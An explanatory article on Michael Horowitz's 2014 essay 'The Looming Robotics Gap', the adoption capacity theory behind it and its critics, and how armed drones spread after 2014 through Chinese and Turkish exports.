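# Michael C. Horowitz's "The Looming Robotics Gap" (2014) and the spread of military drones

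## What the 2014 essay argued

Drones are aircraft that fly without a pilot on board, either by remote control or along a programmed route. The United States relied on them heavily in its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and by 2014 it operated more of them than any other country. That May, the political scientist Michael C. Horowitz warned in *The Looming Robotics Gap* (2014) that the United States could lose this lead. The magazine *Foreign Policy* published the essay, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted the full text on its website. Horowitz used "robotics gap" to mean a possible future in which the United States no longer leads in military robotics, which for him included ground robots and underwater vehicles as well as drones.

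Horowitz was then an associate professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He had spent 2013 on a fellowship in the Pentagon's policy office, according to the biographical note to Horowitz (2014), *Coming next in military tech*. That article appeared four months before the essay and included parts of its argument.

### Types of drone

Most of the aircraft in the essay are large and reusable. They are usually called medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, and the best known is the American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry missiles. European Security & Defence's *MALE and HALE drone developments* (2025) puts the Reaper in this class, though its ceiling of more than 15,000 metres is close to that of the high-altitude class. A pilot and a sensor operator control it by satellite from a ground station, which can be on another continent.

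Small drones traditionally had no such link and needed a direct radio line of sight to the operator, as the think tank IISS (2026) explains. Both sides in Ukraine have since extended that range with relay drones. One small type, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, is fairly cheap and sends the operator live video from the drone's viewpoint, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drone glossary* (2025). A one-way attack drone carries explosives into its target and is destroyed in the attack. Iran's Shahed-136 is a large example, and an FPV drone with an explosive charge attached is a small one, so the two categories overlap. Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones* argues that long-range one-way attack drones should be called missiles, because they are self-propelled, guided and carry a warhead. Horowitz wrote little about either FPV or one-way attack drones in 2014. The closest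 example in his essay is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without further orders.

### The American lead and the budget cut

Horowitz opened with the successful landing of the X-47B, an experimental American drone, on an aircraft carrier in the summer of 2013. The drone landed with no human at the controls, a task that only elite pilots had performed before. He put the American inventory at about 11,000 drones and more than 12,000 ground robots.

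AIN's *Pentagon Issues 25-Year Unmanned Systems Roadmap* (2014) gives the Pentagon's official count of unmanned aircraft as 10,964 in July 2013. About two-thirds of them (7,332) were Ravens, small surveillance drones that a soldier launches by hand. Only 112, about one percent, were Reapers, the aircraft that rivals were copying.

Horowitz contrasted this lead with a projected fall of more than 33 percent in Pentagon investment that year. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014) has a matching figure, but it covers only research and procurement money for unmanned aircraft, which fell 33.4 percent, or about $1.3 billion, between the 2013 and 2014 budgets. It excludes ground robots, ships, and the cost of running the existing fleet. The number of drones bought per year fell more steeply, from 1,211 in 2012 to 288 in 2013 and 54 in the 2014 request,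 according to a congressional hearing quoted in *Pentagon Drone Programs Taper Off (and New Military Doctrine)* (Aftergood, 2013).

### Foreign programmes

Horowitz focuses most on China. Its Wing Loong, or Pterodactyl, appeared at the 2013 Paris Air Show looking much like a Reaper, and Chinese accounts credited it with similar accuracy. If it was operational, as reported, China could watch a target around the clock and strike it from the same aircraft, which according to Horowitz only the United States, Britain and Israel could then do. Four months after the X-47B's landing, China announced the first flight of the Sharp Sword, a bat-winged drone of the same general shape. These drones are evidence of effort and ambition, but Horowitz relied on an air-show display and the claims of the country that built them to judge their performance.

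Horowitz counted more than 15 other countries working on new military robots. Israel already patrolled its borders with an unmanned ground vehicle, the Guardium, and the waters off Gaza with an armed unmanned boat. Russia planned to guard its missile bases with armed ground robots. Territorial disputes with China gave Japan, South Korea and Singapore a reason to invest. In Europe, robots might make up for shrinking budgets. Poland, for example, had considered replacing its Su-22 fighter-bombers with drones. The essay lists Iran once, as an adversary, and names no Iranian system.

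The spending figures in this part came largely from market-research firms, which sell forecasts to industry. Global Industry Analysts expected annual world spending on military robotics to rise from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.5 billion by 2018, with Asia up 67 percent to almost $2.4 billion. The Teal Group put world spending on drones, including civilian ones, at up to $89 billion over ten years. These numbers deserve some caution because the Department of Defense requested $5.6 billion for its own unmanned systems in fiscal 2013, as much as Global Industry Analysts had estimated for the whole world in 2012, so the two can hardly have been counting the same things. Even taken at face value, the world forecast implies modest growth of about 5 percent a year.

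### Commercial robotics

Horowitz thought that civilian companies would shape future military technology more than weapons makers would. Google had bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2013, then the artificial intelligence company DeepMind and the drone company Titan Aerospace in early 2014. Google wanted a consumer market, but Horowitz saw no clear line between civilian and military robotics, since software for a self-driving car might help someone build a remotely driven tank. As such products improved and became easier to buy, foreign militaries could catch up with the United States without matching its research spending, and terrorists could get them too.

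For the first half of this claim he cited a poll of 400 defence experts that he had run with CNAS, in which nearly three-quarters expected commercial firms to gain significant technological influence over the defence sector by 2030. CNAS's *#creativedisruption Survey 1 Results* (2014) reports that a similar share, 71 percent, thought innovation more likely to come from commercial technology than from purely military research. Answers about who would benefit varied with the question. Respondents to CNAS's *#CreativeDisruption Survey 2 Results* (2014) thought emerging technologies would slightly help non-state actors, meaning armed groups that are not governments, in every region. But in CNAS's *#CreativeDisruption Survey 3 Results* (2014), published the day after the essay's date, large majorities expected a major power to field a fully autonomous weapon or shoot down a manned aircraft with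 a drone by 2030, and far fewer expected this of minor powers or armed groups. These answers are compatible if cheap drones spread widely and the most advanced ones do not, a distinction Horowitz's essay does not draw sharply.

Horowitz's example of the terrorist danger now looks weak. In April 2014 the FBI arrested El Mehdi Semlali Fathi, a Moroccan man who was allegedly plotting to use consumer drones to fly bombs into a federal building. He pleaded guilty to one count of immigration perjury, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut's *Citizen Of Morocco Admits Fabricating Refugee Application To Remain In U.S*. He was sentenced to two years after his lawyers persuaded the judge that he had never intended an attack, as Weizel (2014) reported in *Moroccan living in Connecticut sentenced to two years in drone plot case*. Prosecutors were less sure, and said the perjury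 plea helped him avoid a terrorism charge, according to Fox News' *Man who talked about flying bombs into Connecticut building, Harvard*. Either way, Fathi's talk about drones is little evidence of what a terrorist could have done with one.

### Resistance inside the Pentagon

Horowitz wrote that the greatest threat to the American lead might come from the parts of the Pentagon that stood to lose from change. He had developed a general theory of such resistance in a 2010 book. As historical examples, the essay cited the Union Army's initial lack of interest in the Gatling gun and the British Navy's treatment of the aircraft carrier as a mere spotter for battleships. Robots that do more than niche jobs such as bomb disposal change whom a service recruits, how it trains them and who gets promoted, so people whose careers depend on the old arrangements will resist.

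Pilots ran the Air Force, and all but one of its chiefs of staff had flown fighters or bombers. In 2012 the service stopped developing the MQ-X, the armed successor to the Reaper. That left it with no plans for a new armed drone, although it was reportedly working on a stealthy surveillance drone.

That left the Navy with the only armed drone in development, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike vehicle, or UCLASS. It was not yet an officially budgeted programme, and officials had argued for almost two years over what it should be. One option was roughly a Reaper that could land on a carrier, cheap and good enough for hunting terrorists. The other was a far more capable aircraft that could evade air defences and carry a sizable weapons load. Horowitz treated the choice as a test of whether the Navy took robotics seriously. In his January article he had already noted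 signs that the design was moving towards the Reaper-like option.

Horowitz wrote that Army culture was strongly against replacing soldiers with robots, especially in jobs that involve pulling a trigger. General Robert Cone, who had until recently been the Army's head of training and doctrine, had suggested shrinking a brigade from 4,000 soldiers to 3,000 by 2030, but robots would take over transport and supply and the front-line fighters would stay.

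### Consequences, remedies and kinds of claim

Horowitz expected adversaries to challenge the United States and its allies more readily if a robotics gap opened. He also worried about friendly countries' progress in robotics. Many countries rely on American protection because advanced forces are expensive and hard to build, and he credited this reliance with helping to keep order for decades. Easily available military robots would let more states build modern forces, which might make arms races and wars more likely.

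Horowitz recommended more money for research, development and testing; a better system for bringing commercial inventions into the armed services; and freedom for the services to experiment. He put slightly more emphasis on adopting commercial inventions than on funding. He was encouraged that the Senate had just confirmed Robert Work, an advocate of military robotics, as deputy defence secretary.

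The claims differ a good deal in how firmly he made them, and the wording decides what later events can show.

| Claim | Form | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon investment falls by over 33 percent in 2014 | Projection with a date | Later budgets |
| World military robotics spending reaches $7.5 billion by 2018 | Market forecast with a date | Spending data, if definitions match |
| Small militaries and armed groups "will be able to exploit robotics" | Forecast without a date | Who acquires and uses drones |
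| Military robots "will provoke bureaucratic pushback" | Forecast without a date | The fate of American programmes |
| The United States faces a robotics gap | Conditional: "if it doesn't keep up" | Needs a measure of the lead, which Horowitz did not give |
| Adversaries grow bolder | Conditional on a gap | Testable only once a gap exists |
| Arms races and conflict become likelier | A possibility ("may") | Very hard to isolate |

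In one sentence near the end, Horowitz conceded that foreign and commercial progress might erode the American lead whatever Washington did. Some loss of that lead would therefore be consistent with the essay even if the Pentagon took all his advice. The subtitle, which Penn Political Science quotes in a notice, was stronger than the text and described American dominance as already "starting to crumble."

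### Reception

Tobe (2014), in *America's dominance in military robotics is starting to crumble*, recommended the essay to robotics readers and highlighted its commercial argument that military research had once fed civilian industry but that the flow was now reversing. Elkus (2015), in *The A.I. Wars*, likened the robotics gap to the Cold War "missile gap". The comparison is awkward because the Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians feared around 1960 turned out not to exist.

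The most substantial support came from Paul Scharre's *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution* (2014), which ranked the dangers more firmly than Horowitz had. Scharre argued that culture and bureaucracy threatened the American lead more than commercial innovation or falling budgets did. As evidence, he compared how two services used nearly identical aircraft. The Air Force had officers fly its Predators by joystick from the United States. The Army let enlisted soldiers direct its Gray Eagles by keyboard, with automated take-off and landing, but insisted on sending those soldiers to the war zone, even though an internal study had found that flying some missions from home would add surveillance at very low cost. The Air Force neglected software that lets one person control several aircraft, despite a 2010 instruction from the defence secretary to spend nearly $50 million on it. Each service accepted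 the part of the technology that did not threaten its identity. Scharre also rejected the idea that militaries are hostile to all innovation, since they had adopted drones wholesale for reconnaissance.

Scharre was a fellow at CNAS and had worked on drone policy in the Pentagon until 2013. By November 2014 he was writing with Horowitz on autonomous weapons, as CNAS's *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014) records. Because of these ties, his agreement with Horowitz is weaker evidence than the examples he gives.

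The sharpest criticism came from a blog post by AMREL, a supplier to the defence industry, which called the central premise "a load of hooey". An earlier AMREL post, *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap*, advised fellow suppliers on which Pentagon money to pursue. AMREL's commercial interest could have biased it either way, because a supplier likes to hear that budgets will recover but also gains when Washington fears a gap. The blog accepted most of Horowitz's facts, including the dominance of pilots in the Air Force. It objected that advocates of defence spending have always compared a rival's future forces with America's present ones, as if America would stand still. It also argued that a single year's budget is misleading, because ground robots were to get only $13 million in 2014 but $223.9 million over what AMREL called four years (the plan covers five).

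Based on the information available in May 2014, the second objection was half right. The Department of Defense did plan a rebound in funding for all unmanned systems, from $4.1 billion in 2014 to $5.3 billion in 2015. But planned research and procurement funding for drones stayed below the 2013 level of about $4 billion, and the research portion was to be lower in 2018 than in 2014, a poor outlook for a new generation of aircraft. In *Pentagon Plans for Cuts to Drone Budgets* (2014), Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, doubted even the rebound and expected a further reduction in 2015.

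Later spending supports AMREL's position. Gettinger (2017), in *Drones in the Defense Budget*, went through more than 400 budget lines and found $5.63 billion for unmanned systems in 2013, $4.55 billion in 2014, $5.09 billion in 2015 and $6.69 billion in 2016. Spending fell to $5.75 billion in 2017, and the request for 2018 was $6.97 billion. Gettinger's method differs from the Pentagon's, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation, but they show a 19 percent cut in 2014 that was reversed within two years. Gettinger also found $231 million for ground robots in 2014, about 5 percent of the total, whereas Horowitz had put their share below 1 percent and AMREL had repeated the figure of $13 million.

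Horowitz did read too much into one bad budget year. The criticism that he assumed a static America is weaker, because his warning applied only if the country failed to keep up, and a recovering budget is one way of keeping up. Spending on unmanned systems recovered along with the rest of the defence budget, but their share did not grow. By Gettinger's count, they made up 3.3 percent of the Pentagon's investment budget in 2013 and 3.2 percent in the 2018 request.

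## Why some militaries adopt new weapons and others do not

Horowitz based his expectation that the Pentagon would resist robots on adoption capacity theory, which he had set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory tries to explain why some ways of fighting spread around the world and others stay with a few users. According to the theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. A state that can pay but cannot change how it recruits, trains and operates may buy the equipment and get little from it.

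The theory covers only major innovations, meaning large changes in how leading militaries fight. According to *Book Review*, a critical assessment of the book in the Yale Review of International Studies, the process begins at a "demonstration point", when a first user shows what the innovation can do, as the United States did at Hiroshima. Other states then respond. The theory tries to explain only which states are able to adopt a weapon, not why one state wants it more than another does.

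### Money and organizational change

Horowitz called the first demand financial intensity. It depends mainly on the cost per unit and is lower when the technology also has civilian uses.

Horowitz's second variable, organizational capital, is an organization's capacity to change. He measured it in three ways. First, he used internal documents to judge how narrowly a military defines its job. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) gives the example of the US Army, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower in Vietnam made counterinsurgency methods harder to adopt. Second, he used budgets to measure how much a military spends on experiments. Third, he counted the years since the country last changed regime or lost a major war, because older organizations accumulate people who can block a change and whose standing depends on the old methods.

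Horowitz estimated how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much its first user had. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, the concept is defined so loosely that it invites circular reasoning, such as inferring that a state had enough organizational capital because it succeeded. Horowitz saw this danger and wanted organizational capital measured just before an innovation appears, but that works only if the measures are good.

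High costs and organizational upheaval both slow an innovation's spread. High costs favour rich states and tend to preserve the existing balance of power. Upheaval gives the first adopter a longer lead and can hurt the strongest militaries, which are often the most bureaucratic. States that do not adopt the innovation can try to counter it, side with a state that has it, join others against that state, or become neutral.

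| Cost | Organizational change | Spread | Who gains | What non-adopters tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slow, to very few | Rich states that can also reorganize, for a long time | Counter it, ally with a user, or leave the contest |
| High | Low | Slow at first, faster if costs fall | Rich states | Shelter under a user's protection |
| Low | High | Uneven, among flexible organizations | Newer and nimbler actors | Keep their old methods |
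| Low | Low | Fast and wide | Weaker actors, though no one leads for long | Look for a defence |

The last row extends the theory's logic, because none of the book's four cases combines low cost with little organizational change.

### Carriers, nuclear weapons, battleships and suicide bombing

Aircraft carriers make high demands of both kinds. Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its navy, the best in the world at using battleships, at first kept it in the spotter's role that the essay mentions. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Even after everyone could see that this worked, it was hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and China's navy was only starting to become competent after two decades of work, according to Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and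 the Balance of Power* (2018). Most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at lower cost, according to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. The number of successful adopters depends on the standard used, and the *Yale Review of International Studies* criticizes Horowitz for setting it at something like a full American carrier group, which makes France's smaller but working carrier a failure.

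Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require relatively little reorganization, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. Many states that could have built them instead accepted American protection and the obligations that came with it. Horowitz expected the cost to fall as knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience. The Yale Review of International Studies cites North Korea, which got the bomb despite being very poor, as evidence that a state will find the money if it wants a weapon badly enough. Horowitz's theory can partly account for North Korea, because a state can spread the cost of a nuclear programme over many years. But it does not explain why North Korea made that sacrifice when richer countries did not.

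Battleship fleets fall in the middle on both variables. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a steel battleship armed entirely with big guns, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own. This helped Germany gain on Britain after a period of inferiority, because Germany was a new naval power without a large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

Suicide bombing is cheap but organizationally difficult. Horowitz cites a cost of about $150 for a bomb, but a group must find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently from fighters who expect to escape, and accept the loss of members. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed followers, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had made the tactic famous, before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa.

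Horowitz tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Forty-one had used suicide bombing. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adopting suicide bombing was 50 to 60 percent for the youngest, 27 percent at age 15 and less than 1 percent at age 51. Among other groups, the probability was never above 7.5 percent, and its decline with age was not statistically significant. Horowitz thought religious networks passed on the necessary knowledge.

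Horowitz used individual groups to explain why some adopted suicide attacks and others did not. The Provisional IRA, founded in 1969, judged its operations partly by whether its own members survived, and it never adopted the tactic. Fatah, an older Palestinian organization with long experience of hijackings and assaults, adopted it years after Hamas did. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka were not a religious group, yet they carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group. Horowitz attributed this to the organization's young age, its broad view of its task and its early training with groups abroad.

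### The dispute over age and size

This statistical test drew the most detailed criticism. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that the evidence on suicide terrorism does not support the theory once they correct problems in its research design. They considered age a poor measure of a group's flexibility and size a better one. Horowitz had borrowed the idea of "disruptive" innovation from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, whose work explains why large firms struggle with such innovations. Christensen also gave examples of young firms that failed to adapt and old ones that succeeded.

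The Gillis sorted groups into four size bands, from under a hundred members to more than ten thousand. If larger groups were less flexible, they should have adopted suicide bombing less often. Instead, size either made no difference or made adoption more likely.

Horowitz replied in January 2015 that Gilli and Gilli had misunderstood the theory, according to their *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015), which quotes him at length. He had drawn on a wide range of management research and saw no theoretical reason to expect size to matter. He also objected that their size bands were too coarse, since one band put a group of 100 with a group of 1,000. The Gillis answered by citing a footnote in his 2010 article, where he suggested that size might hinder disruptive innovation but that the data to test this were lacking. The footnote supports them less than they imply, because it is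 attached to a sentence in which he says that size is less likely to affect the adoption of disruptive innovations.

Their objection to how Horowitz calculated age is more damaging. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had long since disappeared. A group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. He was therefore measuring when a group was founded rather than how resistant to change it had become. Eighteen of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when suicide bombing was already famous, and some may have formed intending to use it.

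Horowitz defended the measure by restating the prediction that groups founded before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s should be less likely to adopt it than groups founded afterwards. He also pointed out that most adopters were young when they first used the tactic. But without the ages of the groups that did not adopt it, this cannot show that youth made adoption more likely. His restated prediction also does not separate the effect of flexibility from the effect of exposure to other groups' suicide attacks.

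The Gillis also argued that Horowitz had treated every group as if it wanted to adopt suicide bombing, so that any group that chose not to looked unable to. They proposed that groups turn to suicide bombing when they face strong armies, and measured that strength by armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. When they included this measure, Horowitz's age variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, and that there was no evidence that countries with more armoured vehicles guarded these targets better. The Gillis conceded that their measure was imperfect but thought it was the best available.

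The Gillis have the stronger statistical argument. They did not reject the wider theory, however, and their later work on drones also stressed organizational obstacles. The choice between age and size makes little difference for the American armed services, which are both old and large. It matters more for a small, old insurgency or a large, new army, because the two measures give opposite results.

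### A Reaper and a cheap attack drone

Horowitz did not rate drones on his two variables in the 2014 essay, so the ratings here are inferences from his definitions.

A Reaper-class drone requires a fair amount of both money and organizational change. The buyer must pay for the aircraft, its ground crew, a satellite link, mechanics, and analysts to interpret the video. Few armed groups could assemble all this. The organizational demand depends on how the drone is used. An air force that uses it to watch and strike insurgents can add a unit without changing its fighter squadrons, but replacing crewed fighters with drones would change who gets promoted. The theory would therefore predict that drones spread gradually among states with money, mostly in the less disruptive role. Other states might invest in air defences or rely on an ally's drones. A foreign supplier can make it cheaper to start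 a drone force, but the buyer still has to train the crews and analysts.

An FPV drone carrying explosives is cheap and uses parts with a large civilian market, so its financial intensity is low. Its organizational demands on an armed group may also be low. Horowitz described the suicide bomber as a substitute for artillery, missiles and other expensive weapons, and a one-way attack drone can in turn replace the bomber. The group can still guide the explosive to its target, but instead of a volunteer who will die, it needs someone who can fly the drone, who is easier to recruit. None of the book's cases combines low financial intensity with low organizational demands, and the theory's logic implies that such a weapon will spread quickly and widely, giving the first adopter only a short lead. A larger weapon such as the Shahed-136 demands more, including a factory or a foreign supplier, launch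 crews and accurate target coordinates, but it doesn't need a pilot.

A large army can buy a few hundred FPV drones without changing much, but fighting with them in very large numbers requires many trained operators, a steady supply of replacements and commanders willing to move money away from tanks and aircraft. So the same weapon can be organizationally easy for a militia to adopt but hard for an established army. Horowitz made a similar point in 2018, when he wrote that swarms of cheap, networked systems could make expensive aircraft and ships vulnerable and that leading militaries would find the change difficult. Drawing on Theo Farrell's research on the Irish Army, he added that weaker militaries often copy the look of stronger ones even when it does not suit them. For that reason, some might keep a few advanced crewed aircraft when cheap, disposable drones would serve them better.

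Cheap drones also reveal a gap in the theory, which covers whether a state has adopted an innovation but not how much of it the state has. As the Yale Review of International Studies notes, the Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, though in very different numbers. The effect of cheap drones comes largely from their numbers, so knowing only that a state has them is little help in judging that effect.

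### The theory inside the 2014 essay

The essay never names adoption capacity theory, but much of its argument depends on it. Horowitz's examples of the Gatling gun and the British carrier show organizations failing to use weapons they could already buy or build. The changes he expected robots to force in recruiting, training and promotion are what the theory calls organizational demands. His emphasis on commercial robotics amounts to a claim that the financial demands will fall. Both kinds of demand appear in his remark, in the text that CNAS posted, that advanced forces were "too expensive and difficult" for other countries to build.

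Robotics therefore combines falling costs with high organizational demands, the combination that, according to the theory, a leading power has most to fear. Horowitz thought that countries without a legacy of excellent fighters, tanks and carriers might find robots easier to exploit. The United States was already the best at fighting on land, at sea and in the air, so many of its officers saw any change in the character of war as a risk. The Royal Navy was in the same position with the battleship. The officers' wariness of change explains why Horowitz ranked the Pentagon's own bureaucracy as perhaps a greater threat than China.

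When robots are both cheap and easy for militaries to absorb, the theory gives less support to the essay's focus on the Pentagon, because the American lead could shrink even if the U.S. armed services reorganized well.

### Artificial intelligence

By 2018 Horowitz was applying the theory to artificial intelligence (AI), and he had to adapt it. He considered AI an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, because it can go into many kinds of equipment. He did not yet count it as a military innovation, since no military had used it to change how it fought. The German victory over France in 1940 shows the difference between technology and innovation. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out a new way of combining them.

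Horowitz used the Reaper drone to explain why the cost of AI is hard to estimate. A remotely piloted Reaper and one flown by an algorithm could look identical, because the difference is software. Software is easy to copy, but training an advanced algorithm can take a lot of computing hardware. Many countries could develop military AI if that hardware became cheap, but if it stayed expensive, the technology would spread mainly through trade, government agreements or theft.

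The other uncertainty was whether civilian or military research would lead. If companies developed the useful algorithms, the technology would spread quickly, and firms in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could lead or follow closely. In that case, no military would keep an advantage in quality for long, so countries might compete on quantity again. Image recognition fits this pattern, since much the same software can tag personal photographs and drone video. Militaries can also accept it easily, because no senior officer's status depends on watching the footage.

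If the most important military uses of robotics had no civilian counterpart, an early lead would last longer. The competition would be mostly among the United States, China and Russia, and a country that failed to reorganize around the technology would fall further behind. Horowitz's example of such a use was software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, which few companies have reason to develop. Even borrowed civilian software might need costly protection against hacking and jamming. He did not predict whether the most important uses would have civilian counterparts.

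## Who acquired drones after 2014

Adoption capacity theory implies that Reaper-class drones should spread gradually among states that can afford them, while small explosive-carrying drones should spread quickly to almost anyone. The record since 2014 fits both predictions fairly well. But the theory leaves out the policies of the countries that sell drones, which mattered a great deal. Many owners have also struggled to use the drones they bought.

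### How many states

*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) counts three countries with armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Eighteen more obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Some of the 18 may have had theirs before "The Looming Robotics Gap" appeared in May 2014, but many did not. Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* lists the first deliveries to Iraq and Saudi Arabia in 2015 and Jordan's purchase in 2016.

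Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against the spread of armed drones, keeps a separate count of states that operate armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, excluding one-way attack drones. By its count, there were 26 operators in May 2022 and 48 in March 2025, the latter figure from its *Armed Drone Proliferation*. Its November 2026 list has 54 entries, with Kuwait, Croatia, Malaysia and Belgium among the additions. It lists another eight countries, including Canada and India, as close to operating such drones.

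The totals of 21 and 54 are not directly comparable. Horowitz and his co-authors counted countries that had obtained armed drones, whereas Drone Wars UK tries to list current operators of one class of aircraft and includes several doubtful cases. Definitions can change the total considerably. CNAS (2017) wrote that more than 30 nations had armed drones or were developing them, well above the 21 that Horowitz's team found two years later.

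The essay named Japan, South Korea and Singapore as countries with a reason to invest in military robots, but none of them is on the list of 54. South Korea flies unarmed surveillance drones of this size and has agreed to build an armed American design, with deliveries from 2028. Japan and South Korea may be absent because they have American protection, which, in the theory, is an alternative to adopting a weapon, but they could equally have different priorities.

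### Threats, regimes and technical capacity

Horowitz co-wrote two statistical studies of which states acquire drones. In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz assembled what they called the first systematic dataset on drone acquisition. They tested whether states get drones because they want them or because they are able to, and found support for both explanations. States facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and a state's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

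The finding about technological capacity supports adoption capacity theory's general idea that ability limits adoption. But it does not test either of the theory's variables, because a country can have excellent engineers and an air force that refuses to reorganize. The finding about threats concerns demand, which the theory excludes by design.

The later study, *Who's prone to drone?* by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), examined which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, regime type had no significant effect. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann attributed the change to China's entry into the export market, which made armed drones easier to get, mainly for non-democracies. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

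Mixed regimes lagged in acquiring drones in the first study and democracies did in the second, so the results seem to differ on regime type. The second study includes more years of Chinese exports, which may explain the difference.

From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were over eight times as likely as democracies to obtain armed drones, according to the researchers' article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Al Majalla reprinted in full. DroneXL (2020), a trade news site, gave the figure as four times in its summary of the same research. The *Foreign Affairs* figure is the better one to use because it comes from the researchers themselves. The ratio does not mean that a typical non-democracy was likely to have armed drones, because only 18 countries of any kind acquired them in those nine years.

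The argument that China helped spread drones to non-democracies is based partly on timing and partly on who its customers were. Eleven of the 18 new owners bought from China, and nine of those 11 were non-democracies in the year they first did so. Wars in the Middle East could also have raised demand among non-democracies after 2011, but the study considered security threats such as terrorism and still found that regime type had a separate effect.

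Adoption capacity theory does not easily explain this result, because it assumes that a weapon requires the same money and organizational change from every state. Chinese exports lowered the barrier far more for some states than for others, largely because of politics. A poor autocracy with a rigid army could buy a type of drone that the United States would not sell to a richer democracy. The theory can account for falling costs, but it needs another variable for who is willing to sell to whom.

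### Export rules and the rise of Turkey

The United States was reluctant to sell drones because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary 1987 arrangement to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Under its rules, the United States usually avoids exporting systems that can fly more than 300 kilometres with a payload of more than 500 kilograms. The regime covered drones because in 1987 they mostly flew one-way missions to test missile accuracy, or surveillance missions over very short distances. The rule later applied to the Reaper too, although it flies for many hours and returns to base. Between 2011 and 2019, the United States exported armed drones only to France.

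China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it says that it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the limits. It also places fewer conditions on buyers than the United States does. A 2015 American policy required buyers to obey international humanitarian and human rights law, and France at one point needed American permission to deploy its Reapers.

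In July 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the regime to make it easier to export drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper. American sales remained rare. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) covers transfers of military drones of all sizes from 1995 to September 2023. It lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries from 2018 onwards. Turkey made 65 percent of these sales, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, or about six sales.

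These are shares of sales by three countries, not of the world market, and a sale of two aircraft counts as much as a sale of 24. They leave out Iran and Israel. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) uses CNAS data to rank Iran fourth and Israel fifth among drone exporters, behind Turkey, China and the United States.

CNAS blames the MTCR for giving China and Turkey their opening. This explains well why the Americans were absent in the 2010s, but explains less well why Turkey kept selling so much more than they did after Washington relaxed its rules. CNAS also mentions that Turkey could deliver quickly and that its drones got good press from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Three years is also a short time to judge the new rules. India, for example, signed for 31 American drones in October 2024 and expected to receive them in 2029, though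 a trade dispute could have ended the deal before then.

Price probably mattered too. Croatia paid about $95 million for six Turkish Bayraktar TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft. Canada agreed to pay $1.8 billion for 11 American SkyGuardians with ground stations, support equipment and initial weapons, or more than $160 million each. The comparison is crude because the aircraft and packages differ, but a tenfold gap changes which countries can afford to start buying drones. In the theory's terms, this is a fall in financial intensity. The effect is visible in Africa, where 51 of the 84 transfers in the CNAS dataset took place after the start of 2020. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Togo all received TB2s in 2022.

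"The Looming Robotics Gap," which CNAS posted in 2014, never mentions Turkey. The Turkish army received its first six TB2s in March 2016 and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. Drone Wars UK counts 24 countries that have obtained their first armed MALE drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021, while Chinese exports have declined. Horowitz was right that the technology would spread beyond the three countries that then had it, and right about China for the rest of that decade, but he did not foresee that Turkey would become the main exporter. His brief warning that progress by friendly countries could also hurt the United States fits Turkey, a NATO ally, better than most of what he wrote about rivals.

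### Owning drones and using them well

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, the critics of Horowitz's work on suicide bombing, argued that owning drones is different from being able to build them or use them well. Building them requires an advanced industry, and using them well requires a suitable organization and infrastructure. If they are right, a list of owners exaggerates how far drone warfare has spread.

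Several domestic programmes support the industrial part of this objection. India worked on an armed MALE drone for more than a decade before giving up in January 2024. Indonesia spent at least seven years on its Black Eagle before cancelling it in 2022. Russia's Orion entered service in 2020 after long development, and two years later Russia was importing armed drones from Iran. But Iran and Turkey, neither of which is among the richest countries, both built working drones and exported them, so wealth alone does not determine which countries can succeed.

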